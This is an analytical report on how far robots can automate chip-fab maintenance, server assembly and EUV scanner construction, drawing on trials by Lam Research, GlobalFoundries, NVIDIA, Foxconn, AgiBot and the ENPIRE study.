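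According to Tom's Hardware's *STMicro to deploy humanoid robots to its legacy fabs in Europe*, people are barely present in the cleanest rooms of leading fabs in Arizona, Texas, South Korea and Taiwan. But such fabs still have large staffs. When the US government agreed in 2024 to subsidise three TSMC fabs in Arizona, it expected them to create about 6,000 direct jobs, or 2,000 each. Many of those jobs involve desk work or tuning the process. A chip maker's payroll also understates how many people its fabs depend on, because equipment makers' employees do some of the work on the machines they sold. Lam Research (2026), for example, opened an office in Boise, Idaho, for about 150 staff who work with the memory-chip maker Micron on research and volume production.

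### The jobs that are left

Even modern fabs need people to move materials between floors and unpack deliveries, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung, SK hynix, and Micron form unlikely alliance to standardize robot charging*. In older fabs, workers also still push boxes of wafers between machines on carts. People also install new machines and connect them to power, gases, vacuum, cooling water and exhaust. Lam Research's chief executive, Tim Archer, told investors that its customers care most about how quickly they can get machines delivered, installed and producing, according to MarketBeat's *Lam Research Sees Advanced Packaging Growth Above 70%*.

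Companies that want to automate the remaining work focus mostly on preventive maintenance. Inside an etching machine, residue builds up on the chamber walls and some parts wear away, so technicians regularly open the chamber to clean it and replace the worn parts. Semiconductor Engineering's *Using Predictive Maintenance To Boost IC Manufacturing Efficiency* gives the example of doing this after several hundred wafers. The machine loses production time if technicians do this too often, but it may break down with wafers inside if they wait too long.

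Most fabs schedule maintenance at fixed intervals, based on past experience and what the head of one software supplier called "a healthy dose of educated guessing" in Semiconductor Engineering's *Predictive maintenance cuts equipment downtime while boosting fab efficiency*. A chamber that spends five minutes on each wafer processes almost 300 a day, so a part that lasts several hundred wafers needs replacing within days. Other parts last for months. If everyone left a modern fab, the hoists could keep delivering wafers, but the chambers would soon be overdue for cleaning, and yield would probably fall well before the machines stopped.

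Opening a machine by hand also creates problems. People shed particles, so technicians at Polar Semiconductor, an American chip maker, must put on a full-body gown before entering the production area, according to Plant Services' *Maintenance Mindset*. In *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation as a Key Enabler*, Shim lists contamination, process variation and exposure to hazardous materials among the risks of manual maintenance. A fab could therefore have good reason to use a robot for this work even if the robot saved no wages.

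### A maintenance job with Dextro

Lam's maintenance cobot, Dextro, shows how much of such a job a robot can take over. Lam launched it in December 2024 for two series of its Flex machines, which etch insulating films. Oitzman (2024), in *Lam Research’s Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency*, describes a cart that carries a robot arm and its controls. A job goes roughly like this:

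1. The fab takes the etching machine out of production.
2. Someone guides the cart to the machine and docks it there.
3. The arm picks up the tool it needs, using a wrist that can change tools quickly.
4. An engineer or technician operates the arm remotely while it does the task.
5. The cart undocks and is free for the next machine.

At launch, Dextro could do three tasks. One was installing a replaceable part and pressing it into place, which helps the machine etch evenly near the edge of the wafer. Lam says the robot does this more than twice as accurately as a person. Another was tightening the bolts that seal the vacuum chamber, a repetitive job for which Lam puts the error rate by hand at up to 5%. If that rate is per bolt rather than per job, a chamber with ten bolts would have up to a 40% chance of at least one mistake. A badly tightened bolt can change the chamber's temperature enough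 to take the machine out of production.

The third task was cleaning polymer off the chamber's side walls. People who do this need heavy breathing equipment, and the robot can do it without anyone disassembling the lower part of the chamber.

Dextro's arm is an ordinary industrial model, the UR5e from Universal Robots. It reaches 85 centimetres and holds up to 5 kilograms, so heavier parts need a person or another machine. Oitzman writes that the maintenance tasks require repeatability finer than one micrometre, but Universal Robots specifies about 30 micrometres for this arm. Any finer positioning would have to come from the tools it holds or from surfaces on the machine that guide a part into place. Careful design of the parts and tools can make up for an imprecise arm, much as snap-together parts did for IBM's printer robots.

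The robot does only the middle of the job. Before it can reach inside, the chamber has to be brought up to air pressure and opened. Afterwards, the chamber has to hold a vacuum again and process test wafers correctly before it returns to production. The three tasks Lam announced for the robot don't include any of these steps or finding out why a machine failed.

Each task takes Dextro up to 30 minutes, including docking and undocking, and usually takes two to four times as long by hand. Lam says one Dextro can serve up to 100 chambers if each needs it once a month. At 30 minutes each, that is 50 hours a month, compared with 100 to 200 hours by hand. If a technician stays with the robot throughout, it saves 50 to 150 hours of technician time a month, or at most about one full-time job per 100 chambers.

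The gain in output may matter more to customers. Lam's finance chief said chip makers were using roughly 100% of their capacity, MarketBeat reports, so a machine that is back in service an hour earlier can produce more chips. Lam also says a machine is more likely to work properly at the first restart after robotic maintenance. Dextro can therefore speed up production while leaving a technician in charge. But these figures all come from Lam, which sells the robot and hasn't published how much more its customers produce with it.

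Dextro has improved since its launch. Statementdog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026) transcribes Lam's earnings call for the June 2026 quarter, on which Archer said that since the start of the year, Lam had doubled the number of maintenance tasks it could automate. He said many of the uses Lam first proved in flash memory factories were spreading to factories for DRAM, the working memory of computers, but that the rollout was still in its "very early stages".

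The number of robots needed is unlikely to hold up automation. Lam has more than 40,000 chambers in use for etching conducting films alone. If one robot could serve 100 chambers, about 400 robots could serve them all. The slow part is working out how a robot can safely do each task on each type of machine.

Some of those tasks are much harder than tightening a bolt. Joel Warner, an engineer at Samsung's fab in Austin, Texas, told a trade conference that putting an O-ring (a rubber seal) into a machine, or screwing in a screw, was still a significant challenge for general-purpose robot hands, Semiconductor Engineering reported. These hands have fewer independent movements than a human hand, in which he counted 23. Dextro avoids much of the problem by using a special tool for each task and working on machines that Lam itself designed, but a fab also has machines from many other companies.

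### Inspection rounds in Singapore

GlobalFoundries, an American chip maker, has the best published record of robots moving around a fab by themselves. Since April 2026 it has used two Spots, four-legged robots made by Boston Dynamics, at its Singapore site. International Business Times Australia's *Robot Dog Spot Logs 90,000 Inspections as Boston Dynamics Expands GlobalFoundries Deal* describes them working in the sub-fab, the cramped area below the production floor that houses pumps, pipes and support equipment. Boston Dynamics (2026) reports that by mid-November they had walked nearly 900 kilometres and completed more than 90,000 inspections, with 99% of missions successful. Each robot averaged about 200 inspections and two kilometres a day.

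A success rate of 99% is good for inspection rounds, because another robot or a person can usually repeat a missed one. Boston Dynamics doesn't define a mission or say what happened in the other 1%. If each robot went on ten missions a day, a mission would fail about every five days, and somebody might have to go down and fetch the robot. A robot that replaced parts inside the machines would need a much higher success rate.

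The 90,000 inspections also didn't all replace work that people used to do. A GlobalFoundries engineer told Semiconductor Engineering that robots can watch over equipment that staff had inspected very rarely or not at all. According to a Boston Dynamics case study, GlobalFoundries chose Spot for its plant in Burlington, Vermont, instead of installing thousands of fixed sensors. The plant's equipment lasts a long time and needs only occasional readings, so moving one set of sensors around was cheaper than putting sensors on everything. When Spot finds an overheating pump, a person still has to repair it. A Boston Dynamics manager said the benefit was that maintenance teams would spend less time looking for problems and more time fixing them.

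With the latest Spot hardware and software, GlobalFoundries set up 875 routine inspections in two weeks, and it plans to more than double that number. It is also extending its use of Spot in Vermont and Singapore and at its sites in Malta, New York, and Dresden, Germany.

GlobalFoundries will start testing Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, in early 2027, becoming the first customer outside the car industry to do so. The Korea Times' *Boston Dynamics takes Atlas into chip factories in partnership with GlobalFoundries* reports that the partners will look for suitable tasks, work out how to fit the robot into the fab, and train it for specific operations. They haven't yet announced any tasks. We may therefore learn which jobs engineers think are worth trying well before we learn whether Atlas can do them reliably.

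### Humanoids for old fabs

STMicroelectronics, a European chip maker, expects to put more than 100 humanoid robots into its factories over the next few years. Its head of manufacturing showed a video of the first one loading a wafer carrier into a machine. The robots will do routine and physically demanding work, and the company says it will retrain its workers for more specialised roles.

Tom's Hardware notes that this is far less automated than the newest fabs, where hoists do the same work. STMicroelectronics designed its older fabs for human workers decades ago, and replacing those fabs would be expensive and would require dealing with complex regulations and negotiating with unions. Europe's chip subsidies mainly support the first factories of their kind, so many older plants don't qualify.

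The plan makes sensible use of a general-purpose body and would give engineers years of experience with humanoids around real wafers. But even if all 100 robots work perfectly, they will only bring old fabs closer to what new ones could do 20 years ago. To take a fab beyond that point, they would also have to do maintenance or repair.

On 1 September 2026, Samsung set up a permanent team to develop robots for its chip plants, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Samsung forms team dedicated to developing robots for chip plants*. The team is likely to start with maintenance work that contractors and on-site engineers do now. It is still collecting data and deciding where robots should travel, where they should work and how the plant should store parts for them. Because parts and procedures differ from machine to machine, Samsung first has to standardise the work. The newspaper's industry source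 thinks fabs will be easier to automate than the unpredictable places where general-purpose humanoids have to work, because a fab's routes and equipment are fixed in advance.

Samsung wants to turn its factories into "AI-powered autonomous factories" by 2030, and its rival SK hynix aims to have an autonomous fab by then. People might still work in these factories. A company could reasonably call a fab autonomous if software ran production and robots did most of the routine maintenance, even if technicians still made repairs.

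Tokyo Electron, a large Japanese maker of chip-making equipment, is adding NVIDIA's software to Epsira, its system for making machines more productive. It plans to use robots for maintenance, train them partly in simulation and have AI help find faults, Herald Business reports. Tokyo Electron has not given figures for the robots' performance. Epsira also uses AI to lengthen the time between wet cleanings, when technicians open a machine and clean it with liquids. Fewer cleanings could remove a good deal of manual work before robots are ready to do it.

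### A forecast of eight years

In 2025, SEMI asked 79 respondents from companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix how long it will take to automate maintenance. On average they expected automated preventive maintenance to take 8.23 years, and about half said ten, according to *반도체 업계 "자동화 8년 걸린다…공정 로봇 도입, PM 표준화부터 이뤄져야"* in the Korean business newspaper 아시아경제. SEMI's working group in Korea used the survey, interviews and a review of the technology to write a white paper on the subject, according to SEMI's *Smart Manufacturing*.

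Counting from the summer of 2025, the average answer falls in late 2033 and the most common answer in 2035. If exactly half the respondents said ten years, the others must have averaged about six and a half, which would be early 2032. The typical answer was several years later than Samsung's and SK hynix's own targets, even though the survey included employees of both companies. The respondents and the companies may mean different things by automation, or companies may set targets partly to make automation happen sooner.

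Shim describes the result as an average gap of more than eight years between recognising the need for standards and using automation in factories. This gap is the respondents' forecast, though the description makes it sound like a measured delay. The two decimal places also imply too much precision. If the answers had a standard deviation of three years, for example, the average would have a sampling error of about eight months either way, even with a perfectly random sample.

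According to Shim's *Charting the Path to Autonomous Fab*, SEMI Korea led the survey and openly invited chip makers, equipment suppliers and integrators around the world to take part. The sample therefore wasn't random, and the people who responded probably care more than most about automating maintenance. They may be too optimistic because they sell it, or unusually realistic because they have tried it. Respondents may also have pictured different milestones, such as the first fab to automate most of its scheduled maintenance or an ordinary fab that has automated all of it.

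A survey like this is good evidence of what people close to the work expect and what obstacles they see, but much weaker evidence of when the work will be finished. The survey also covered only preventive maintenance, so even if the average is exactly right, people may still be repairing unexpected breakdowns in 2033.

### Why the white paper blames standards

The white paper attributes the wait to missing standards rather than missing technology. To replace a part, a robot has to locate it, grip it, signal the machine to open and check that it is safe to reach inside. How it does each of these differs between machines. Equipment makers also organise their data differently, so software that predicts wear on one company's machine may not work on another's.

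Spare parts present a similar problem, because more than 97% of the handling of parts is not designed for robots, according to Shim. Before a robot could fetch a part, the industry would need to agree on packaging, labels and a way to identify the contents. Most fabs still rely on people to pack and transport parts, and even a robot that could install a part would need a person to unwrap it first.

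Companies want common standards because they would reduce the work of connecting robots to factory equipment. If ten equipment makers and ten robot makers each had to connect their products to all of the other group's, they would have to develop 100 connections. With one standard, each of the 20 companies would only have to make its own products meet it. SEMI wants standards in eight areas, including machines that robots can easily work on, interfaces that suit any robot, and modular equipment. Its Japanese members have started groups on how maintenance robots should communicate and how mobile ones can operate safely.

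Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, which together make almost all the world's DRAM, have also formed an early-stage group to agree on a common way to charge mobile robots, covering batteries, connectors, charging stations and the data they exchange. A fab with several kinds of robot may now need a separate charging station for each kind, and floor space is expensive. Later, the fab's production software could schedule each robot's charging. According to Tom's Hardware, the industry first explored common robot standards about a decade ago but made little progress until recently. The AI boom has given chip makers more money and a stronger reason to agree, but charging is one of the easier things to standardize.

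SEMI develops standards, so it has an interest in concluding that the industry's problem is a lack of them. Warner's account of O-rings and screws suggests that technology is also a problem. The two explanations are compatible, because a standard could remove some of the need for dexterity. If every machine held its seal in a rigid frame that slid into place, a robot would not have to handle loose rubber.

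However, a new standard wouldn't change machines already in use, and fabs keep their equipment for a long time. If SEMI's members agreed on a robot-ready design in 2028, and equipment makers needed two years to introduce it, the first suitable machines would arrive in 2030, when most machines in existing fabs would still be older ones. New fabs could have much more automated maintenance within ten years, but older fabs would still need people or robots with better hands.

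People also have to put the standards into practice. A manager at the robot maker Kuka told Semiconductor Engineering that his company's biggest challenge was a lack of experienced integrators who understand both mobile robots and chip making. AI might ease that shortage by doing more of the engineering before it makes robots more dexterous.

### What would settle the question

The clearest proof that a fab can run without people would be a large, modern fab that operated for a year with nobody entering the production floor, the sub-fab or the parts store. Its output and yield would have to match those of a similar fab with staff. Robots would have to unpack deliveries, make unplanned repairs and maintain one another. If people controlled any of the robots remotely, the owner would have to report those hours as human work.

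The trial would need to be long, because a fab could have people service every machine beforehand and then rely on that work for a week or two. Advanced chips also take up to 20 weeks to make, so a month-long trial would end before anyone could test the first chips started during it.

Chip makers are unlikely to start by having robots maintain a whole fab, but they could learn a lot from having robots maintain a group of etching machines through many complete cycles, including some faults that engineers had not prepared the robots for. They could also publish how many times people have to enter a fab per thousand wafers. If that number keeps falling towards zero as robots spread, Cotra's forecast will look more likely. If it levels off after a few years, that will be good evidence that the last 1% is as hard to automate as Lee expects.

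Even if robots completed 1,000 maintenance jobs in a trial without help, their true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at the 95% confidence level. Suppose a fab has 300 machines with four chambers each, and every chamber needs one job a month. That makes 14,400 jobs a year, so at that failure rate the robots would need help about 43 times a year. A chip maker could cover that with a small crew on call, but a fab with no people would need other robots that could handle every failure.

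## How well robots assemble electronics today

Server factories also use parts like the O-rings and screws that robots struggle with in Samsung's fab. Machines have placed components on circuit boards for decades, but people still do much of the work of connecting finished boards to power, cooling and each other. Instrumental, which sells software for finding manufacturing faults, says GB300 servers are assembled largely by hand, with over 30 trays in a rack and hundreds of connectors to join.

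### Why boards were easy and cables are hard

Placing components is easy for a machine because engineers designed the process around it. Small components arrive on reels of tape, all facing the same way. A nozzle lifts each one by suction, a camera checks its alignment, and the machine corrects the angle and lowers the component onto a dab of sticky solder paste. When the board goes through an oven, the surface tension of the melting solder pulls slightly misplaced components into line. The machine also doesn't have to fit parts into one another or handle parts that bend.

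The machines still have to be extremely reliable. If a board has 10,000 components and 99% of boards must be right the first time, only about one placement in a million can go wrong.

A plug has to reach its socket in the right position and at the right angle. If a plug 30 millimetres wide is tilted by one degree, one end is half a millimetre higher than the other, which can be enough to jam it or bend a pin. Just before contact, the plug and the gripper hide the socket from the camera, so the robot has to judge from the forces on its fingers whether the plug is sliding in, resting on the rim or stuck. The cable also pulls on the plug. Six numbers can describe the position and angle of a rigid part, but a cable can take any number of shapes and changes shape as the robot moves it.

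Bright Machines, which sells automated assembly equipment, says that one of the hardest problems in automating server assembly is guiding delicate connectors through a tangle of cables. Its system combines cameras with force sensors.

Robots can practise in simulation without their mistakes damaging anything, but NVIDIA says engineers long believed that simulating this kind of contact in real time would take too much computation. NVIDIA's researchers made it possible with a program called Factory, which runs on graphics processors and reduces the number of contact points to calculate. They have since trained robots in simulation to use force measurements, then transferred the skills to real arms without retraining. They have also written software that simulates camera-based touch sensors like those in Adelson's robot fingers. This work weakens Brooks's argument that touch lacks the data that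 speech and images had, though parts that bend remain harder to simulate than rigid ones.

### The GB300 trial

The best public test of robots on this kind of work is the one NVIDIA and Foxconn described in October 2026. They chose two jobs on the GB300 test trays, which NVIDIA uses to check its computing systems before they go to customers. The jobs were installing the busbar, a thick metal conductor that distributes power, and plugging in four cable connectors. NVIDIA has since removed the cables from the design of its next tray, but many other products still have them.

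To install the bar, the robot has to grip it, carry it to the tray, set it in place and fasten it with screws at 16 points, ServerNews reports. Four connectors, two large and two small, have to go into tight sockets on the server board.

Engineers from NVIDIA's robotics laboratory in Seattle and its Isaac robot-software team worked on the trial with Foxconn, according to World Journal's *Nvidia攜鴻海攻AI 機器人幫大忙 伺服器產線自動化首曝光*. They built new hardware as well as software:

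- 3D-printed fingers that adapt to the part they are holding
- precise force sensors, which can help a robot to notice when a plug is catching
- a custom model for pose estimation, which means working out an object's position and angle from camera images

Ordinary vision software struggles with server parts because the connectors are tiny and the metal around them is shiny. NVIDIA already had a general model, FoundationPose, which it says it trained on more than five million computer-generated images to recognise the position and orientation of objects the model had never seen. The team still built a special model for the server parts, which suggests that general-purpose vision wasn't good enough for this job.

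ServerNews gives both the results and the targets:

| Job | Success rate | Target | Time taken | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Installing the power bar | over 95% | 99.5% | 160 seconds | 124 seconds |
| Plugging in the connectors | 90–95% | not given | 40 seconds per cable | 72 seconds for all four |

The robots came closer to the target time with the bar than with the cables. A robot that takes 40 seconds per cable needs 160 seconds to do four one after another, more than twice the target. Damaged connectors are a bigger problem than slowness, because a factory can make up for slow robots by using more of them.

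The bar result is better than it looks. If the success rate covers the whole job, including all 16 screws, the robots already drive each screw correctly at least 99.7% of the time. To reach 99.5% for the whole job, they could fail on no more than about one screw in 3,200, even if they never mishandled the bar. Meeting that target would require about 90% fewer failures.

The success rate for connectors may apply to each connector or to a full set of four. If it applies to each one, the robot gets all four right on only 66 to 81% of trays.

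ServerNews reports that the technology is not ready for mass use, partly because the robot arms are hard to coordinate when they plug in connectors. That sounds like a software problem, which better AI could plausibly fix. The need for special fingers suggests that hardware was also a limit. The trial therefore gives some support to both sides of the argument about whether software or hardware holds robots back.

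### Targets that look like results

Several news reports make the trial look more successful than it was. UDN's *輝達分享與鴻海最新自動化成果 機器人組裝GB300成功率突破95%* and IThome's *英伟达与鸿海展示自动化成果，机器人组装 GB300 的母线成功率超 95%* both list the robots' actual success rates next to their target times, and leave out their actual times. Both use the word "target", but IThome lists the figures together as core process indicators, so a hurried reader could easily think the robots had installed a bar in 124 seconds.

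World Journal also reports that the whole cycle took no more than twice as long as a skilled worker needs. The measured times make this doubtful, and "no more than twice" may well have been another target rather than a result. The robots took about 320 seconds for the bar and the four cables, so the claim is true only if a skilled worker needs at least 160 seconds for the same work. If NVIDIA set its targets at twice a worker's time, a worker would need 98 seconds, and the robots took more than three times as long.

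The companies said that using robots had improved the success rates of critical assembly steps, Focus Taiwan reported. The improvement could be over people or over earlier versions of the robots. Neither ServerNews nor World Journal reports how often people get the same steps right, which we would need to know to judge the claim. Robots are already worth using if people fail on more than one bar in 20, but they still need to improve a lot if people fail on only one in 1,000.

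### How errors compound

Small failure rates compound in assembly, as they do in a fab. If each operation succeeds 99.5% of the time, only about 61% of units get through 100 operations without a fault. At 99.99%, about 99% do. By this calculation, the GB300 robots' 95% success rate would leave fewer than one unit in 100 faultless.

But it assumes the robot never gets a second try. A factory can check each connection with a camera, a force reading or an electrical test, and have the robot redo any that failed. The table shows the share of units with no remaining fault after 100 operations, assuming a second attempt is as likely to work as the first.

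| Success per attempt | No retry | One retry, all failures caught and harmless | One retry, a tenth of first failures missed or beyond repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 78% | 48% |
| 99.5% | 61% | 99.8% | 95% |
| 99.99% | 99% | over 99.99% | 99.9% |

If inspection catches every failure, allowing one retry for a robot that succeeds 99.5% of the time reduces failures more than raising its success rate to 99.99% would. Retries also add little time, since even a robot that succeeds 95% of the time makes only about 5% more attempts. So NVIDIA's target for the bar is more sensible than the simple calculation suggests.

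The right-hand column is probably closer to real factories. A plug that goes in crooked may bend a pin, which retrying won't fix. A plug that is only three-quarters of the way in may pass an electrical test and come loose months later. Retries are also less useful when the cause of the failure persists. If glare made the robot misjudge a socket's position, it may well misjudge it again.

For a factory meant to run without people, the important number is how often the robots need human help. Suppose a plant makes 1,000 trays a day, each with one bar and four connectors, and robots get one retry per part. If inspection catches every failure and no attempt does any damage, robots that succeed on 95% of attempts would need help 12 or 13 times a day. At 99.5%, they would need it about once every eight days. One technician could easily handle either workload, which is good for the manufacturer,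 but Lee expects companies to stop automating in that situation.

AI can also increase output while people keep doing the assembly. NVIDIA says software from DeepHow follows the motions of people assembling GB300 boards at Foxconn and checks them against the standard procedure. It says the software is helping to raise first-pass yield, the share of units that need no rework, by 3%.

### Tablets at Longcheer

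AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, has reported far higher reliability in a working factory. Over six days at a plant where Longcheer, a contract manufacturer, makes tablet computers, its robots handled about 17,000 tablets with a reported success rate of 99.99%. At that rate, they would have failed about twice, roughly 500 times less often than robots that succeed 95% of the time.

The job appears to have been loading tablets into testing machines and removing them. If so, it is more like placing components on a board than plugging in a cable, because every tablet is rigid and the same shape, and nothing has to slide into a hidden socket. This suggests that robots using learned control can already be very reliable when the parts are easy to handle, and that the difficulty in the GB300 trial came mainly from the connectors and screws.

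The plant handled 17,000 tablets in six days, or about one every 30 seconds if it ran around the clock. There were two failures, so the true success rate is very likely above 99.96%.

But a success rate doesn't measure how often people stepped in. Someone might have straightened a stack of tablets, restarted a stopped robot or cleared a jam without anyone recording a failed attempt. AgiBot's figure would be much stronger evidence for factories without people if the company also reported how many times workers touched the robots, the tablets or the testing machines. Six days is also too short to find out how the robots' hands wear.

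### Robots that coding agents train

In both factory projects, human engineers had to prepare robots for a particular job. A supply chain contains so many jobs that this preparation could take decades. *ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could do much of this work. The researchers, from NVIDIA, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley, gave AI coding agents control of eight robot stations and told them to find a way to do each task. The team included Ken Goldberg, who has warned of the 100,000-year gap in robot training data.

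Each station had two six-jointed arms with simple two-jaw grippers, several cameras, a computer with one graphics processor, and its own coding agent. The work had two stages.

In the first stage, people helped the agent set up the task. They recorded a few minutes of successful and failed attempts, and the agent wrote a program to tell the successes from the failures. For pins, the program combined the camera image, the height of the gripper and an estimate of the force on it. The agent also wrote a routine that reset the parts after each attempt, so that nobody had to stand by and do it.

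In the second stage, the agents worked on their own. They read research papers, wrote control software, trained neural networks, ran them on the robots and studied the failures. They shared their code, so an agent could copy what had worked at another station. On the pin task, a few ideas accounted for most of the progress. The best one raised the average success rate by almost 11 percentage points, while later ideas added about one point each.

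The tasks were to push a T-shaped block into position, insert pins into holes 4 millimetres across, cut the end off a zip tie, and seat a graphics card in a motherboard. Xiao and colleagues report 99% success on the first three and "a high success rate" on the graphics card. The agents reached that rate after reading a summary of what other agents had learned from inserting the pins. In the video, one arm passes the card to the other, which lines it up with the slot and pushes it in with a slight seesaw motion, according to *Nvidia reveals AI robots that taught themselves to install GPUs into motherboards* in Tom's Hardware.

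The 99% success rate includes any task the robot completes within eight retries. If eight attempts were independent, a robot that succeeded on only 44% of them would complete the task 99% of the time. Xiao and colleagues point out that the attempts are not independent, because the robot can react to what went wrong, and they argue that recovering from mistakes is part of dexterity. That is reasonable for a pin, which can survive several bad attempts, but less so for an expensive server connector. The figure therefore can't be compared directly with the GB300 results unless those also allowed retries.

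For the pins, the agents had to succeed 50 times in a row. A policy that works 98% of the time has a 36% chance of doing that in any given 50 attempts, so a single streak is weak evidence that a policy is reliable enough for a factory. The reset routine also put the robot at the start of the hardest part, such as holding a pin above its hole. This made practice efficient, but a factory robot has to do the earlier steps just as reliably.

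Going from one station to eight cut the time to learn the pin task from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes, and the time to learn the block task from about five hours to two. Eight times as many robots therefore learned only two to three times as fast. With more robots, the agents spent more of their time reading each other's work, the robots were idle more, and the amount of AI computation grew faster than the number of robots.

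Xiao and colleagues tested agents that used models from OpenAI, Anthropic and the Chinese company Moonshot AI. When the agents had to write control programs for the block without training a neural network, all three succeeded in simulation, but two failed with real blocks because friction and the arms' behaviour varied between attempts.

Even so, the study is good evidence for Cotra's view that robots are held back more by their brains than by their bodies. The grippers had no touch sensors, so the agents used the torque in the gripper's motor as a rough substitute and found it crucial for noticing slips. This was enough to insert pins and graphics cards. The agents also needed only hours of practice, where Goldberg's comparison might suggest years, though each policy did only one narrow task.

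If the method works on factory parts, preparing robots for new jobs could become much cheaper. Eight stations working together, at 40 minutes per kind of connector, could learn to handle 200 kinds in under six days. People would still have to help set up each task, and setup might take far longer than the practice. Like other trial-and-error methods, this one can't teach a robot to avoid faults that appear much later, such as a connector that comes loose after a year.

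A reader of the Tom's Hardware article objected that a well-designed assembly line would have installed hundreds of thousands of cards in the time the robots took to learn. That is true for a product that sells in those numbers, but ENPIRE is more attractive for the many odd jobs Cotra describes, each of which is rarely needed.

### Foxconn looks beyond humanoids

In 2025, Tom's Hardware reported in *Nvidia products could be made using humanoid robots* that Foxconn had trained robots to pick up objects, insert cables and do assembly work, and was considering using humanoids to assemble servers at a new plant in Houston, Texas. Foxconn and NVIDIA later said they expected to start using humanoids there in the first quarter of 2026, according to Assembly Magazine.

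Foxconn has since described more modest jobs. In March 2026 it showed an industrial humanoid picking and placing parts, driving screws and carrying materials, according to UDN's *鴻海於 GTC 首次公開與 NVIDIA 合作開發的 AI 工業機器人細節*. NVIDIA lists similar work for the wheeled humanoids in Foxconn's factories, plus tasks that take two arms. Neither list includes work with cables. In Instrumental's *Foxconn’s Humanoid Push Will Start Small in Houston, Engineer Says*, a Foxconn engineer said the company still had to collect data, and a sales director at Solomon, an automation company, guessed that humanoids would need about three years to become fully functional.

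Liao (2026), in *Foxconn charts its own path beyond humanoid robot hype*, noted that robots received less coverage at Foxconn's October 2026 technology show than the year before, and that Foxconn emphasised industrial and medical robots over two-legged ones. Foxconn hasn't given up on humanoids, since it still advertised a "Robotics and Humanoid zone" at the show (Foxconn, 2026).

Foxconn has also been pursuing ordinary robot arms with better software. In November 2025 it announced a joint venture with Intrinsic, an Alphabet-owned robotics company, to put AI-driven robots into Foxconn's American factories (Gordon, 2025, *Intrinsic, an Alphabet company, and Nvidia supplier Foxconn will join forces*). The two companies plan to develop workcells, stations that combine robots with the equipment for a particular set of jobs. Intrinsic named AI servers as a possible use, according to The Robot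 Report.

Legs are of little use on a flat factory floor, and a robot that stays at one station doesn't need a battery. For server assembly, the useful parts of a humanoid are its arms, its hands and the software that controls them, and a company can buy those separately. Foxconn's choice fits Drexler's argument that simpler machines will do most factory work, but it is only weak evidence about whether learned control will succeed.

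Lee would treat a lack of humanoids as a sign that people still have an essential role. At Foxconn, that lack would be weak evidence, because a large server plant has enough volume to pay for specialised stations. Small suppliers and repair crews have more to gain from a robot that can change jobs every hour. Other server makers seem to be taking a similar approach to Foxconn's. World Journal reports that Quanta, Wistron and Wiwynn are all putting more effort into automated lines at their new plants.

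### What would settle the dexterity question

NVIDIA and Foxconn could learn a lot just by repeating their trial. To show with 95% confidence that a robot plugs in connectors successfully at least 99.99% of the time, they would need about 30,000 insertions in a row without a failure, which would take one robot two weeks at 40 seconds each. The result would be more convincing if they published every retry, damaged part and instance of human help, and if they shook and heated some of the finished trays to find weak connections.

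A high score on one tray would show that engineers can solve one connector problem with enough effort. Automating a whole supply chain would require robots to do the same with unfamiliar products. A better trial would give robots a day to learn each of ten products they had never handled, with ordinary cables, hoses and seals. The robots would have to use the same hands throughout, and nobody could redesign the parts for them. If they matched skilled workers' error rates on all ten, it would be hard to argue that electronics factories still need people because robots lack good enough hands or sense of touch. If they failed, skilled workers could operate the same robots remotely, with good cameras and force feedback, to show whether the software or the hands caused the failure.

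## Building the machines that make chips, and closing the supply chain

A server factory repeats the same connection thousands of times a day, so its robots get plenty of practice. Companies that build chip-making machines sell too few to give robots much practice. The extreme case is the EUV scanner, which only ASML makes. ASML shipped 44 of the standard model in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026). A supply chain that renews itself without people must be able to build EUV scanners or make the chips that depend on them another way.

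### How the scanner works

The main parts of an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine are a light source, a column of optics, a mask, a vacuum chamber, a wafer handler and a wafer stage. ASML spent more than €6 billion over 17 years developing the technology, according to its *EUV lithography systems*.

A formula called the Rayleigh criterion, which appears in ASML's *Strategic report*, gives the width of the smallest feature a lithography machine can print:

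CD = *k*₁ × *λ* / NA

Here *λ* is the wavelength of the light, NA (numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can gather, and *k*₁ depends on the process. EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. With *k*₁ at 0.32, the standard scanner, which has an NA of 0.33, prints features about 13 nanometres wide, and the newer High-NA model, which has an NA of 0.55, prints features about 8 nanometres wide.

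To make EUV light, a generator fires 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second into a vacuum, where a powerful laser hits each one twice. The first pulse flattens the droplet, and the second turns it into a plasma hot enough to give off the light, which a curved mirror collects.

Air and glass both absorb EUV light, so the scanner works in a near-vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects only about 70% of the light, which leaves less than 3% after ten reflections. The mirrors also have to be very smooth. Zeiss, the German company that makes them, says that if one were the size of Germany, its largest bump would be just under a tenth of a millimetre high. Zeiss is ASML's only supplier of these optics.

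The wafer lies on a stage that floats on magnets and accelerates seven or eight times as fast as a falling object. As the wafer moves under a narrow strip of light, the mask moves in step above it. A second stage lets the scanner measure the next wafer while it prints the current one.

Each of these parts can pass its own tests and still fail in the finished machine. A stronger light source gives off more heat, which can shift a mirror and spoil the alignment between two layers of a chip, as Silicon Canals points out. If 100 small, independent errors each displace the pattern by 0.1 nanometres, they partly cancel, and the typical total is 0.1 × √100, or 1 nanometre, but if heat pushes them all the same way, the total is 10 nanometres. Engineers can find these faults only by running the parts together, which is why so much of the work is system integration.

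### From mirror to working machine

The mirrors are among the slowest parts to make. Zeiss grinds, polishes and coats them at Oberkochen in southern Germany, measuring the surface repeatedly. A High-NA mirror weighs several hundred kilograms and takes months to machine, according to Zeiss' *High-NA-EUV lithography*. Zeiss checks it in a vacuum chamber five metres by ten, which is another complicated machine that has to be built in very small numbers. The chamber has over 100,000 parts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output*.

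Technicians then mount the mirrors in metal frames and adjust them to within a fraction of a micrometre, by hand or with help from robots. In a High-NA scanner, the optics that project the pattern have more than 40,000 parts and weigh about 12 tons. The optics that light the mask have another 25,000 parts.

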